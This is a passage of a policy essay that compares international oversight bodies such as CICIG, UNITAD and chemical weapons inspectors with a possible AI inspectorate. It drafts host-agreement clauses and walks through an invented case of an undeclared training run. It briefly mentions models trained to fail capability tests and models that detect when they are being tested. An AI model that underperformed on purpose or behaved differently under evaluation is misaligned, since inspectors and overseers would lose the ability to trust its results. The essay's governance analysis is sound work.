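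A later protocol extended inspection to more locations but kept the exclusion for security activities. Under the rules for private sites, reprinted by CustomsMobile, an owner who lets an IAEA team in agrees to show it any area, item or record it needs, except those involving the excluded activities or export-controlled military technology.

Here the exception is in the international agreement, so the United States can use it without violating the agreement. But the IAEA cannot draw conclusions about anything the United States excludes. This matters little in the nuclear case, since everyone knows that the United States has nuclear weapons. Under an AI agreement with the same exclusion, inspectors might be able to verify almost nothing, because a government could say that any frontier model had direct national security significance.

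### Weights, logs and interviews

A duty to declare would suit AI developers if the rules could set a threshold as simple as ten tonnes of thiodiglycol. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the chemical regime as a model and proposes a threshold based on the number of calculations used to train a model, possibly starting at 10²⁵ operations. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so the paper recommends that experts revise the limit regularly. Chemical thresholds stay useful much longer because a tonne of thiodiglycol can make as much mustard gas today as it could in 1997.

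The rules on notice, escorts and warrants would work for almost any inspection of an AI developer. The law would need different neutral criteria for choosing targets, because drawing lots among a handful of companies would serve little purpose. Inspectors could instead choose training runs at random from those the developers had declared. Two four-day visits a year suit a chemical plant whose reactors stay in place, but the schedule would have to change for AI because a developer could train and start using a new model between visits.

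Model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, could stay on the company's machines while inspectors tested the model there. The test would resemble the search for undeclared chemicals, since inspectors would report only whether the model exceeded an agreed limit. The weights would not have to leave the country, so even a rule like the 1998 ban on exporting samples would hardly hinder inspections. But a dangerous skill is harder to rule out than a chemical, because a model that has the skill may still fail the test if its developer trained it to fail or the testers asked the wrong questions. Inspectors would also need to confirm that they were testing the model the company actually used.

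Training logs fit the American rules less well. The 1998 act generally keeps inspectors away from research data, which is what they would come to see at an AI developer. Hiding sensitive parts of a log is also riskier than covering equipment at a chemical plant. Inspectors can still see the pipes and tanks when a control panel is covered, but deleting a few lines from a log could conceal the purpose of a whole training run.

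Random selection would work better than redaction. Suppose a developer had hidden ten forbidden jobs among thousands of permitted ones, and inspectors could read in full any job they drew. Opening 5% of the jobs at random would give them about a 40% chance of finding at least one forbidden job, and opening 20% would give them about an 89% chance. The method needs a complete list of jobs and inspectors who can recognise a forbidden one.

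Inspectors also need the logs to survive until they arrive. In August 2025 OPCW staff learned of 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a Syrian military base and asked the authorities to keep them there. When the team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone, and officials said they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. A company could delete logs in much less than 48 hours. The American rule that chemical companies must keep their records is therefore worth adopting, along with automatic backups that staff cannot alter.

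Compensating AI developers for leaked secrets would reassure them, but it could cost the government far more than compensating a company for a leaked chemical process. Sanctioning inspectors and excluding their families would make it even harder to recruit engineers.

Interviews would need the largest change. Under the Convention, inspectors may interview plant staff in the presence of the host state's representatives. That does little harm when an engineer is explaining how a valve works, but an AI researcher who knew of a hidden training run would have to disclose it in front of American officials, perhaps including an FBI agent. The government might itself have approved the run. Inspectors would need to speak to employees alone, so a foreign inspector could learn things about an American company that the American government did not know.

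## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Chemical inspectors have been visiting American plants for 26 years, more than twice as long as any of the Central American commissions lasted. The table compares these inspections with the other eight cases and with Sierra Leone's court.

| Body | Legal basis | Who consented | Who could end it | Funding | Strongest power | Whom it threatened | Outcome |
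|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIG, Guatemala | UN agreement (2006) | Government and Congress | Either side, by not renewing every two years | Foreign donors | Investigating alone and joining prosecutions | Presidents, legislators, businesses | Lapsed in 2019 |
| MACCIH, Honduras | OAS agreement (2016) | Government | Either side, on 60 days' notice or by not renewing | Foreign donors | Choosing and supervising prosecutors | Legislators, the president's campaign | Lapsed in 2020 |
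| CICIES, El Salvador | OAS agreements (2019) | President's office and attorney general | Those two offices | Donors, through the OAS | Advising and reporting to prosecutors | Serving officials | Government ended it in 2021 |
| Khmer Rouge court, Cambodia | National law and UN agreement (2003) | Government and parliament | No fixed term, but the UN could withdraw | Mostly foreign donors | Trying and sentencing | Aged former leaders, later some lesser commanders | Three convicted, other cases blocked |
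| Special Court, Sierra Leone | UN treaty (2002) | Government and parliament | Both sides together | Donors and UN grants | Trying and sentencing | Mostly the government's wartime enemies | Finished in 2013 |
| Special Tribunal, Lebanon | Agreement that the Security Council brought into force (2007) | Cabinet, without a vote in parliament | UN, after consulting Lebanon | Lebanon 49%, donors 51% | Trying suspects in their absence | Members of Hezbollah | Closed in 2023 |
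| Specialist Chambers, Kosovo | EU agreement, constitutional amendment, statute (2014–15) | Assembly, by two-thirds | EU, by declaring the work finished | EU | Trying and sentencing with foreign judges only | Former guerrilla leaders, including a president | Still sitting |
| UNITAD, Iraq | Security Council resolution (2017) | Government | Iraq, by not asking for more time | UN dues and donations | Collecting evidence | Islamic State | Closed in 2024 at Iraq's request |
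| Judges' panel, Ukraine | Statute (2018) | Parliament | Parliament, by simple majority | State budget and foreign aid | Vetoing candidates | Doubtful judges, indirectly senior officials | Screened two competitions |
| Chemical inspectors, United States | Treaty (1997) and statute (1998) | President, Senate, then Congress | United States, on 90 days' notice | Member states' dues | Entering declared plants | Almost nobody | Still inspecting |

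Six of the ten bodies survived, meaning that they finished their work or are still doing it. Their hosts closed the other four or let their mandates lapse. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died. That rate is similar, but it covers up to two centuries, and CICIG, the longest-lived of the four, lasted twelve years.

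All four bodies that closed were investigators. No host country closed a court, whether the court was inside the national system, like Cambodia's, or outside it, as ICTJ, a group that works on justice after mass abuses, classes those of Lebanon and Sierra Leone. The most likely reason is that the courts dealt with past events and a short list of suspects, so a hostile government could expect them to finish. A commission can open a new case against whoever holds office next year. An AI inspectorate would have no natural end either, because developers keep training new models.

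An institution's survival is also a poor measure of its success. Cambodia's court reached its last appeal partly because Hun Sen's appointees had blocked the cases he disliked. Ciorciari, discussing his own book on the blog The Page 99 Test (2021), wrote that those "stillborn" cases had damaged the court's legacy.

### Breadth of domestic consent

Ciorciari argues that joint bodies perform well when the host's officials, their foreign partners and the local public want compatible things. Such agreement tends to produce clear treaties that parliaments ratify, and bodies that do good work then gain supporters who protect them. If he is right, bodies with broad consent should last longer.

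Legislative approval matches survival in five of the seven cases. The legislatures of Kosovo, Sierra Leone and the United States all voted for bodies that survived. In El Salvador and Iraq, only the executive or a couple of offices agreed, and the bodies closed. Guatemala and Lebanon are the exceptions. Guatemala's Congress and Constitutional Court both accepted the CICIG agreement, yet the commission lapsed. Lebanon's parliament never voted on the tribunal, which still finished its main case.

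Broad consent in Guatemala made early termination difficult. The court could hold President Morales to an agreement that Congress had approved, but only until it expired. Lebanon could not close its tribunal because that decision belonged to the UN, but the lack of consent hurt the tribunal's work. Ciorciari notes that the tribunal could not catch its suspects or do much to explain itself to the Lebanese public.

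Ciorciari's wider claim about compatible interests is harder to test than a claim that can be checked by counting votes. Observers usually learn that the partners' interests differed when the partners quarrel, and by then differing interests can explain any failure. Testing the claim would require a record of what each side wanted when it signed.

### Strength of powers

The table shows little sign that hosts were more likely to close bodies with stronger powers. The courts could impose life sentences, and no host closed them. UNITAD could not charge anyone, yet Iraq asked it to leave. MACCIH and CICIES had weaker powers than CICIG but did not last as long. The American and Ukrainian cases do fit this pattern, since outsiders with narrow tasks have stayed.

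EULEX, the EU mission in Kosovo, also counts against the idea. It had the deepest powers in Reinold's comparison and lasted from 2008 to 2020, about as long as CICIG.

Modest powers seem to help a commission get established more than they help it stay. Carlos Castresana, CICIG's first commissioner, told Reinold that having no power was "a big problem but also a big opportunity", because neither the attorney general nor the interior minister took the commission seriously when it arrived. By his account, it later forced out a tenth of the national police, the attorney general and five high-court judges. Reinold's interviewees mostly thought its powers were about right, and she argues that stronger ones would have provoked a fiercer reaction. She may be right, but the officials who underestimated CICIG in 2008 no longer did by 2017, even though its legal powers had not changed.

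### Whether the targets controlled renewal

This explanation fits more cases than any other. Morales was under investigation when he refused to renew CICIG. Hernández's campaign had received some of the money that MACCIH's partners were tracing. CICIES was helping to investigate Bukele's officials. In Kosovo, by contrast, the accused included the president and a former speaker of the Assembly, but the EU decides when the court has finished. Hezbollah could bring down a Lebanese government but could not end the tribunal's mandate. Sierra Leone's defendants were mostly out of power. American chemical companies do not decide whether the United States stays in the Convention.

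Cambodia partly fits this pattern. The elderly defendants had no influence, so the government let their trials proceed, but it resisted when prosecutors pursued lower-ranking suspects.

Iraq and Ukraine do not fit this pattern. Islamic State had no say in UNITAD's renewal, and the government that closed the team was an enemy of Islamic State. Some Iraqi politicians had reason to fear what witnesses might say about their allies, but the dispute over evidence and the death penalty is enough to explain the closure. In Ukraine, the panel screened judges for a court that tries officials such as members of parliament. Parliament could abolish the panel by a simple majority but has not done so.

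There is also a risk of confusing cause and effect. Investigators choose their targets, so whether the targets control renewal depends partly on the investigators. A commission that leaves the president alone will pass this test, perhaps because it is timid.

### Outside support

The best evidence for this explanation comes from comparing CICIG in 2015 and 2018. Its agreement and legal powers were the same in both years, but firm American pressure protected it only in 2015. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Learning from the Collapse of CICIG, MACCIH, and CICIES* (2021) reports that Otto Pérez Molina said after his arrest that he deeply regretted extending the mandate and had done so only because of that pressure. As a disgraced president, he had reasons to blame foreigners, but other accounts of 2015 agree with his.

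Ukraine and Kosovo also fit, since both governments want to join the EU. So does Honduras, where American support was lukewarm. El Salvador is harder to fit. Bukele closed CICIES in June 2021, five months after Joe Biden took office, when Washington was again pressing Central American governments about corruption. That July, Guatemala's attorney general dismissed the head of FECI, CICIG's old partner unit, despite the same pressure. Reinold's interviewees disagreed about how much influence Washington still had. One thought "the Gringos" could achieve whatever they wanted, while another saw much more resistance than when the embassy had only to click its fingers.

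Iraq closed UNITAD although the Security Council had created and paid for it, while the United States has kept its chemical inspectors even though no one could force it to.

The sponsoring organisation's support matters too. CICIG's staff told Reinold that the UN would have preferred a quieter commission and did too little to defend them publicly, because it feared that the government would retaliate against other UN programmes in Guatemala. An AI inspectorate attached to an organisation with much other work in the host country would risk the same lack of support.

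Two of these explanations work better together than separately. Hosts tend to close a body when the people it threatens control its renewal and no outsider imposes serious consequences for closing it. This fits Guatemala in 2019 and Honduras, and explains why Guatemala in 2015 and Ukraine turned out differently. El Salvador fits only if American pressure was too weak to count, and Iraq does not fit at all. With ten cases and a free choice of conditions, though, some combination will match almost any pattern, so this explanation needs testing on the next commission.

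### Success or overreach

Reinold (2020) wrote that CICIG had to stop "not because it was so ineffective but because it was so effective", as it had reached Morales and his family. *Too Much Success?* (Call and Hallock, 2020) describes a wider backlash, in which former political enemies united against the commission as its cases took in more businessmen, officials and parties. Support for CICIG in opinion polls nevertheless stayed at 70% or higher in its last years.

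The rival account blames the commission and its founders. Farah's *The End of the CICIG Era*, which draws on interviews with both supporters and opponents, concludes that the mandate was vague from the start, that CICIG went beyond it, and that people came to see its choice of cases as political. Many Guatemalan leaders had welcomed help against murder and clandestine intelligence networks but did not think money in politics was the commission's business, and some did not think it was a crime.

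Farah's main example is the prosecution of Morales's son and brother. The case involved less than $35,000 and concerned events from 2013, before Morales ran for president, and the courts acquitted both men. A former CICIG official told Farah that pursuing it "was tone deaf and cost us a lot of political support". CICIG's defenders answer that Guatemalan prosecutors had asked for help because the case was so sensitive, and that refusing would have looked like fear or favouritism.

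Farah also describes a businessman who turned against CICIG because former president Álvaro Colom, on the centre-left, soon left jail while Pérez Molina stayed in it. Guatemalan judges made those decisions, and the commission targeted people from both sides. But a body can lose allies who think it is biased, even if they are wrong.

The claim that the mandate was vague is weaker. Lemus (2019) cites a 2016 study by Navas that attributes the commission's success to its "very permissive, explicit and clear mandate". Navas wrote when CICIG had just brought down a president, while Farah wrote after it had closed. The text of the agreement was the same, so hindsight probably explains much of the difference.

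Farah also doubts that CICIG succeeded, and puts Guatemala's impunity rate in 2018 at 98%, about the same as in 2002. Reinold credits CICIG with reducing impunity by 25%. The figures probably measure different things, since estimates of impunity for homicide alone are lower than those for all crime. Reinold's explanation holds even if impunity did not fall, because it depends on the commission having frightened powerful people, which it plainly did, and not on a lasting fall in crime.

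In her later interviews, Reinold came somewhat closer to Farah's view. Several people told her that the fatal mistake of Iván Velásquez, the last commissioner, was investigating Morales. Castresana thought that a commissioner should consider how a case would affect political stability. Velásquez recalled that business leaders asked how far he would look into their affairs, and turned against the commission when he said he would go as far as the evidence led. Reinold concludes that a commissioner who chooses the order of cases strategically will protect the commission better.

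Such restraint can help a commission last longer while doing less of what its founders wanted. InSight Crime's *Guatemala Elites and Organized Crime* reports that Castresana's own prosecutors brought him information linking a former interior minister, Carlos Vielman, to a notorious set of killings. He held back, saying that the evidence was too weak or the political moment wrong. Some of the prosecutors thought he had grown too close to the elites who supported him.

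If governments opposed these commissions because of overreach, they should accept a commission with the excesses removed. Honduras comes close to testing this. Its mission could not bring cases itself, but the government still wanted it kept away from the anti-corruption prosecutors because it objected to the cases no matter who brought them.

Guatemala offers no equally clear test. Velásquez remained commissioner to the end, so nobody knows whether Morales would have renewed the agreement under another commissioner. Records of when each business group began paying lobbyists would help. Groups that started before CICIG investigated campaign money had turned against it because of its general conduct, while those that started afterwards were protecting themselves. Private government papers from 2017 and 2018 would help more.

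On present evidence, Reinold's account explains the decision better. Morales acted because he feared prosecution, and the weak case against his family and the complaints about bias gave him arguments and allies. Better conduct by the commission would have made his task harder, but it probably would not have changed his mind.

### What ten cases can support

The ten cases were chosen because something notable happened to them, not at random, and bodies that worked quietly for a few years and then closed are easy to overlook. Liberia would add a different kind of case. From 2005, foreign experts there had to co-sign certain financial decisions with Liberian officials. According to Ciorciari, the scheme brought real benefits while President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf was in office, but its reforms were hard to sustain once domestic commitment faded.

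The cases are also not independent. Honduras and El Salvador copied Guatemala's commission, and their presidents could see that Morales faced few consequences for closing it. Three similar endings in one region within two years are therefore weaker evidence than three independent endings would be. Reinold warns that her findings come from a single case, and Ciorciari calls the whole set of such arrangements since the Cold War modest in size.

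The cases include no state that refused to host a hybrid court or commission. Ciorciari lists the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Libya, South Sudan, Sri Lanka and Syria among those whose governments have resisted proposals for hybrid courts. About a dozen countries had considered a commission like CICIG by 2015, but few created one. Any study of how such bodies fare therefore covers only hosts that were willing to admit them or too weak to refuse. The United States and China currently belong with the refusers, at least on AI.

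Except for the United States, every host in the table also depended on outsiders for money, security or recognition when it agreed. Iraq needed foreign help against Islamic State in 2017 and much less of it by 2023, when it asked UNITAD to leave. That matches Ciorciari's observation that withdrawing consent gets easier as a state recovers. Because the hosts in nine of the ten cases were dependent, those cases offer little evidence of how a strong state behaves. The American case offers little as well, because the inspections have put very little burden on American companies.

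The hybrid bodies are a small and uneven sample, but they can still be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the comparison often helped because the two technologies differ. It is useful to know in advance when a successful nuclear policy would clearly fail for AI. The hybrid bodies similarly provide a list of the methods that hosts use against outsiders, from refusing a visa to rewriting a definition, though they cannot predict how many years an AI inspectorate would last.

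### The company and the official who renews the mandate

In Guatemala, the person under investigation decided whether the investigators could stay. An AI inspectorate would examine a company, but a president or legislature would decide whether to renew the inspectorate's mandate. If the explanation that fits the most cases is right, this separation should help the inspectors. The chemical inspections are an encouraging precedent.

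But companies can influence the decision without making it themselves. Guatemala's business families supported CICIG while it investigated politicians, then lobbied against it once it turned to their own campaign contributions. A leading American developer could turn officials against the inspectorate without bribes or threats, by arguing that inspections that set the company back also set the country back in its race with China, and an official who believed this would close the inspectorate out of patriotism.

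It is uncertain how strong this influence would be. The American government has acted against its own developers, placing Anthropic's newest models under export control in June 2026. The United States also has several frontier developers, and each might welcome inspection of the others. The chemical industry backed its treaty because the same rules bound its competitors, and AI developers might support inspection for the same reason if they believed that Chinese companies were being inspected as seriously. The situation would be different if the government were secretly doing the forbidden work with the company, because the company and the official who renews the mandate would then both want to hide it.

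An AI inspectorate would also find it hard to copy the order in which CICIG chose its targets. Global Anticorruption Blog advises commissions to start with former officials, police chiefs and judges, and to investigate the sitting government only after they have built public support. Guatemala had plenty of people in the first group. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and an inspectorate that started with the weakest would at first leave out the models that made the agreement necessary.

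### Great powers as hosts

In 2015 the United States pressed Guatemala to keep CICIG, but nobody could press the United States or China in the same way to keep AI inspectors. Ciorciari remarks that few if any of the governments that sponsored CICIG would have tolerated its powers at home. The United States was the main sponsor, and it would have to host an AI inspectorate itself.

Nuclear history suggests when great powers might agree. In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. If that reading is right, states may consent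 without being pressured, but a country that hopes to keep its lead in AI and a rival that hopes to catch up have little reason to do so yet.

Consent of this kind can also be withdrawn. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that any party may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 90 days' notice, as North Korea showed in 2003. Ninety days is a long time in AI development. Britain's AI Security Institute is more exposed because, as Rost notes, developers can end their voluntary cooperation at any time. Rost compares six arrangements and presents the patterns he finds as hypotheses.

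### Work that can move

CICIG's suspects could flee abroad, but the ministries and customs offices it investigated could not. An AI developer can move much of its work abroad. Model weights are files, and a company could copy them to a data centre in another country. Hatz notes that the spread of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls that rely on hardware. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation.

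Inspectors could therefore lose oversight of a company even if the host government honoured its agreement in full, because the company could train its next model in a state that had not signed. The threat to leave would also give the company more influence at home, since a government that feared losing the industry would be more willing to restrict the inspectors.

A company can send a model's weights abroad overnight, but it cannot move training as easily. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, concentrated at one or a few sites that take a long time to build. An inspectorate would therefore have a better chance of following the training than the finished model, though it would still need the consent of whichever country supplied the electricity.

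Rost identifies another difference, in what inspectors can know. Nuclear inspectors count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and they do not have to be as capable as what they inspect. An AI model may be more skilled than the people testing it, and recent models can often detect when someone is testing them. An inspectorate with a secure mandate and full access could still report in good faith that a model was safe and be wrong.

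## A host agreement for an AI inspectorate, clause by clause

No state has signed a host agreement for AI inspectors, so anyone drafting one has to borrow from the bodies that operated in Guatemala, Iraq and elsewhere. The most detailed draft of a wider AI treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people. It has fifteen articles on training limits, chips, inspections and withdrawal, but none is devoted to the inspectors' legal protection, which a host agreement has to spell out.

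Most clauses require a choice between two options, and the one that protects inspectors better usually leaves the host with less control or less secrecy.

### Legal basis, scope and the duty to comply

An American president could admit inspectors by executive agreement within weeks, or seek a text that Congress approves, with a statute to enforce it. El Salvador's commission had only executive consent and was shut down in a day, whereas Guatemala's Constitutional Court could hold President Morales to an agreement that the Guatemalan Congress had approved. Legislative approval would protect inspectors less in the United States. Galbraith (2018) writes that presidents can legally leave most major agreements and that politics has usually held them back. According to Bradley (2018), the U.S. Congress has never indicated that approving an agreement limits the president's power to withdraw unilaterally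 under its withdrawal clause.

The statute would last longer, because developers would have to open their records until Congress repealed it. Kosovo's constitution goes further and requires the same procedure for leaving a treaty as for joining it, as Helfer (2019) notes in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*. Congress could try to write such a rule into the statute, though a president might contest it. The drawbacks of a statute are delay and unwelcome amendments, such as the presidential right of refusal that Congress added to the chemical weapons act. A large majority doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last, either. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2025) argues that treaties adopted with overwhelming consensus have often proved more fragile than those that emerged from intense disagreement, which is a reason to settle the hard clauses before the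 vote.

The scope clause can describe a danger or set a threshold. CICIG's mandate described a danger, which let the commission follow the evidence into campaign finance but also let its enemies call that overreach. A numerical threshold leaves less room for dispute, but experts disagree about where to set it. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, would start at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ and cover only models with capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. That proposal is modeled on the banking reform after 2008, when governments agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system.

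The lower of Stauffacher's figures is 10,000 times the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. A low threshold catches more hidden work but opens far more companies to foreign inspectors. A high one is easier to accept and suits a small inspectorate, if experts can lower it as training becomes more efficient. The threshold should go in an annex to the agreement so that the host cannot redefine a frontier model on its own, since the Honduran Congress undermined investigators by rewriting domestic law.

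CICIG could demand documents from officials but not from companies. An AI agreement could leave access to contracts between inspectors and developers, in which case the developer decides what they see, as OpenAI does in its current pilot. Or it could oblige the host to legislate, with a warrant procedure for developers that refuse. A workable wording would be:

> Every developer above the threshold shall give inspectors access to the records, systems and staff they request within the scope of this agreement. The host state shall make refusal an offence under its own law.

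Scher and colleagues would also void confidentiality contracts that stop employees from reporting violations. The drawback of a legal duty is that it gives a foreigner's request the force of American law and makes the US government answerable to other governments when a company refuses.

### Access, joint teams and voting

Inspectors can visit on notice or have standing access. Visits expose fewer secrets and work well at chemical plants, but an AI developer can delete a log before inspectors arrive. AI Frontiers compares standing access to what a company's chief information security officer sees, but without the ability to operate anything. Inspectors would also see failed experiments and unreleased plans that have nothing to do with compliance.

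The clause must also cover visas and accounts, since Guatemala kept CICIG's commissioner out by not readmitting him. The host could issue visas for the whole roster before the agreement takes effect, and the inspectorate could create its own accounts. Neither measure would stop an airport official from detaining someone, as happened to Yilen Osorio.

The main choice for joint teams is what happens when national and international members disagree. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a suspected site must open within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it, and officials may search vehicles leaving in the meantime. But the decision requires consensus in an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. Great powers might not sign an agreement without this veto, but it would make the inspection clause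 least useful when one of them was cheating.

The opposite rule lets the inspection go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host gives up the final decision on who enters its companies. Cambodia's court showed that such a default works only if the people who want to continue can take the next step themselves, so international members would need their own credentials. National members could attach a dissent to the report.

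### Immunities, secrets and records

Full diplomatic immunity covers private acts as well as official ones. CICIG's commissioner had it, which gave Morales an argument for expelling him. Immunity for official acts alone is easier to defend in public, and Honduras extended this narrower protection to local staff. An AI agreement could do the same for inspectors and bar the host from expelling them by declaration. The host could still ask a neutral panel to remove an inspector, but it would have to give reasons.

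CICIG's commissioner decided whether to lift the immunity of the commission's own staff. It would be better for the panel to decide. Requiring the panel to find credible evidence of trade secret theft before lifting immunity would be safer than excluding such theft from immunity altogether. With an exclusion, a hostile prosecutor could get around immunity just by alleging theft. The drawback for the host is that some of its own citizens would be partly beyond the reach of its courts, which Guatemala's Constitutional Court refused to allow in 2004.

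The host can protect secrets by removing sensitive material before inspectors see it, or by letting them see everything but take away very little. Redaction works better for a chemical plant than for a training log. Inspectors would see more in reading rooms on the company's premises, from which only short conclusions could leave. Scher and colleagues propose a technical body that would do neither, and would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing. Developers would have good reason to oppose that. But governments that received only conclusions would have to trust the inspectorate, because they couldn't check the evidence themselves.

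The records could stay only in the host state, or a sealed copy could also go to a third country. Iraq's quarrel with the UN suggests that the parties should choose before the first visit. The copy could be encrypted with a key split among the host, the inspectorate and a neutral court, so that any two could open it. The host alone could then neither destroy the evidence nor block its use. However, an encrypted copy of some of its most valuable commercial secrets would be held abroad, and the other two parties could read it over the host's objection. The budget should also pay for search software and trained staff, which the UN's archive in New York has lacked.

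### Funding, publication and disputes

Voluntary donations kept Guatemala from controlling CICIG's budget but let politicians in Washington freeze part of it. Compulsory contributions are more reliable if enough countries pay. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, only Executive Council members pay, so at first either the United States or China could leave the organisation badly short of money by withholding its share. A wider membership would help, as would a reserve covering two years' spending, paid in before inspections begin. Legislatures would, however, lose their yearly vote on funding for a body that works on their own soil.

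Publication can depend on the host's approval or follow a fixed timetable. Honduras received its mission's reports before the public did. An inspectorate could instead publish a brief statement in a standard format on every developer each year, saying whether inspectors found the developer compliant, left a question open or met a refusal. Developers would have a few days to comment, and the host could delay publication of sensitive details but not of the result. If a published result were wrong, investors would react before anyone corrected it.

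CICIG's agreement left disputes to negotiation. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An unresolved complaint then goes to the Executive Council, where that government may hold a veto. Arbitrators the parties had appointed in advance could order access to continue while they considered the case. The host would have to accept that outsiders could rule against its government, although American courts would probably not enforce the ruling unless a statute required it.

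### Duration, termination and handover

CICIG had to seek a new term every two years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to loosen the limits on training. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke concedes that developers could prepare for a fixed end date and lobbyists could target it. Scher and colleagues propose unlimited duration with a review conference every three years. That is safer for inspectors, who would not need the government they were inspecting to renew their mandate, but future governments would inherit a commitment they never made.

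The termination clause can allow a quick exit or require long notice. Finke suggests four months, and Scher and colleagues suggest twelve. During those twelve months, a departing state would also have to disable its large AI chip clusters or hand them over. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept this requirement, and an agreement limited to inspection would not need it.

Drafters can include a survival clause, which keeps some duties in force after the agreement ends. Helfer notes that investment treaties often protect existing investors for ten to twenty years after the treaties end. An AI agreement could preserve the inspectors' immunity for past work, the custody of records and the protection of employees who talked to inspectors. Guatemalan prosecutors sought Velásquez's arrest almost six years after CICIG closed, so a survival period of a year or two would be too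 short. Scher and colleagues go further and propose that governments offer whistleblowers asylum. A host that agreed to this would be accepting that a rival state might shelter one of its engineers.

### Easy exit and willingness to join

Finke argues that governments want a plausible way out because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and that a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. The four-month figure comes from the fear that a country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to match the leading members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would need to be able to respond in that time. Four months is short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites.

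Evidence from environmental treaties points the other way. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, used data on 619 agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, perhaps because long notice protects each member against a sudden exit by the others. But few agreements had such periods, and the study also found that states prefer clauses they have signed before. A climate treaty with a hundred members is also very different from a pact between two rivals, which ends if either leaves.

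Finke's scenario concerns the limits on training, not the inspectors' presence. An agreement could let a member lift its own limits after four months if an outsider caught up, but require twelve months' notice to remove the inspectors. Rivals could then still see what the member did after lifting its limits. This seems better than a single notice period for both.

A long notice period also leaves time for the politics to change. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement's terms delayed the exit until November 2020. The next president rejoined 107 days after the exit. But Trump's second withdrawal shows that a notice clause can do little to stop a government that is willing to wait.

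### An invented case: the undeclared training run

In this invented case, Calder Systems, a developer in California, must declare any training run above 10²⁶ calculations. On 3 March, inspectors notice that jobs labelled as routine testing add up to twice that amount. Calder sues in federal court, claiming that the inspectors read files outside their mandate. On 23 March, the White House announces that the United States is withdrawing.

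| | Terms like CICIG's | Amended terms |
|---|---|---|
| Calder's duty | None, access is voluntary | Statute requires access |
| Host's exit | Two-year term, eight months left | Twelve months' notice |
| Disputes | Negotiation | Arbitration, with interim orders |
| Records | Inspectors' own papers are protected | Copies in the host state and a third country |
| Other parties | Nobody has to tell them | Automatic notice within 24 hours |

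Under terms like CICIG's, Calder closes the inspectors' accounts the next morning. The United Nations agreement gave CICIG the capacity to bring legal proceedings. An inspectorate with the same capacity could go to court, but it would have no right to Calder's files for a judge to enforce. It could also file a criminal complaint, but the complaint would go to a Justice Department that answers to the president.

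The withdrawal is probably a breach, because only the international side has a right to leave early. But no arbitrator can rule on it, and an American court might well decline to second-guess the president on a treaty. The government does not need to win the argument, because it stops renewing the inspectors' visas and the term runs out in November. The inspectors keep their notes, but the logs stay on Calder's machines. Chinese officials, who have followed the affair in the newspapers, have to guess what the run was for.

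Under the amended terms, every party learns on 4 March that inspectors have found an unexplained discrepancy. Copies of the job list and logs are already abroad. The statute keeps the accounts open, but the judge suspends access for two weeks to consider Calder's complaint. In April the arbitrators order access to continue, and the government's notice cannot take effect until 23 March of the following year.

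Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as Helfer points out, a state can also revoke a withdrawal notice before it takes effect. South Africa did so in 2017, after a court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval.

The agreement would still fail in several ways. The inspectors can report the run but cannot stop it, and a three-month run could finish four times before the notice expired. Congress could repeal the statute in June, and American courts would follow the new law whatever the arbitrators had ordered. The White House could also skip the notice period in practice by citing national security and telling escorts to stay at home. Russia similarly suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, alleging American violations, without formally withdrawing.

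The automatic notice could prompt Beijing to start an undeclared run before anyone had established what Calder was doing, and the inspectors might have misread an innocent job. But waiting until they are sure would give Calder and the White House time to cover the matter up. The notice could reduce the risk by stating that the finding is provisional and giving a date for the next report. The engineer who explained the misleading job names still lives in California, and the survival clause protects that engineer only if a future administration chooses to honour it.

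### Reciprocity between the United States and China

No country is strong enough to press Washington or Beijing to keep inspectors, as the United States pressed Guatemala in 2015. But if Washington expelled Chinese inspectors, American inspectors would have to leave Chinese laboratories the same week, and Beijing would face the same loss if it expelled American inspectors. Rivals have relied on this threat in arms control before. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that, in their treaty data, all ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and similar monitoring are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven bans on concealment.

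An agreement could give both sides equal numbers of visas, accounts and inspection days. If one side refused access, it would lose the same access in the other country. This would deal with the slow obstruction that courts found so hard to stop in Guatemala. These losses would need to be gradual, because otherwise a lost visa application could bring down the whole arrangement within days.

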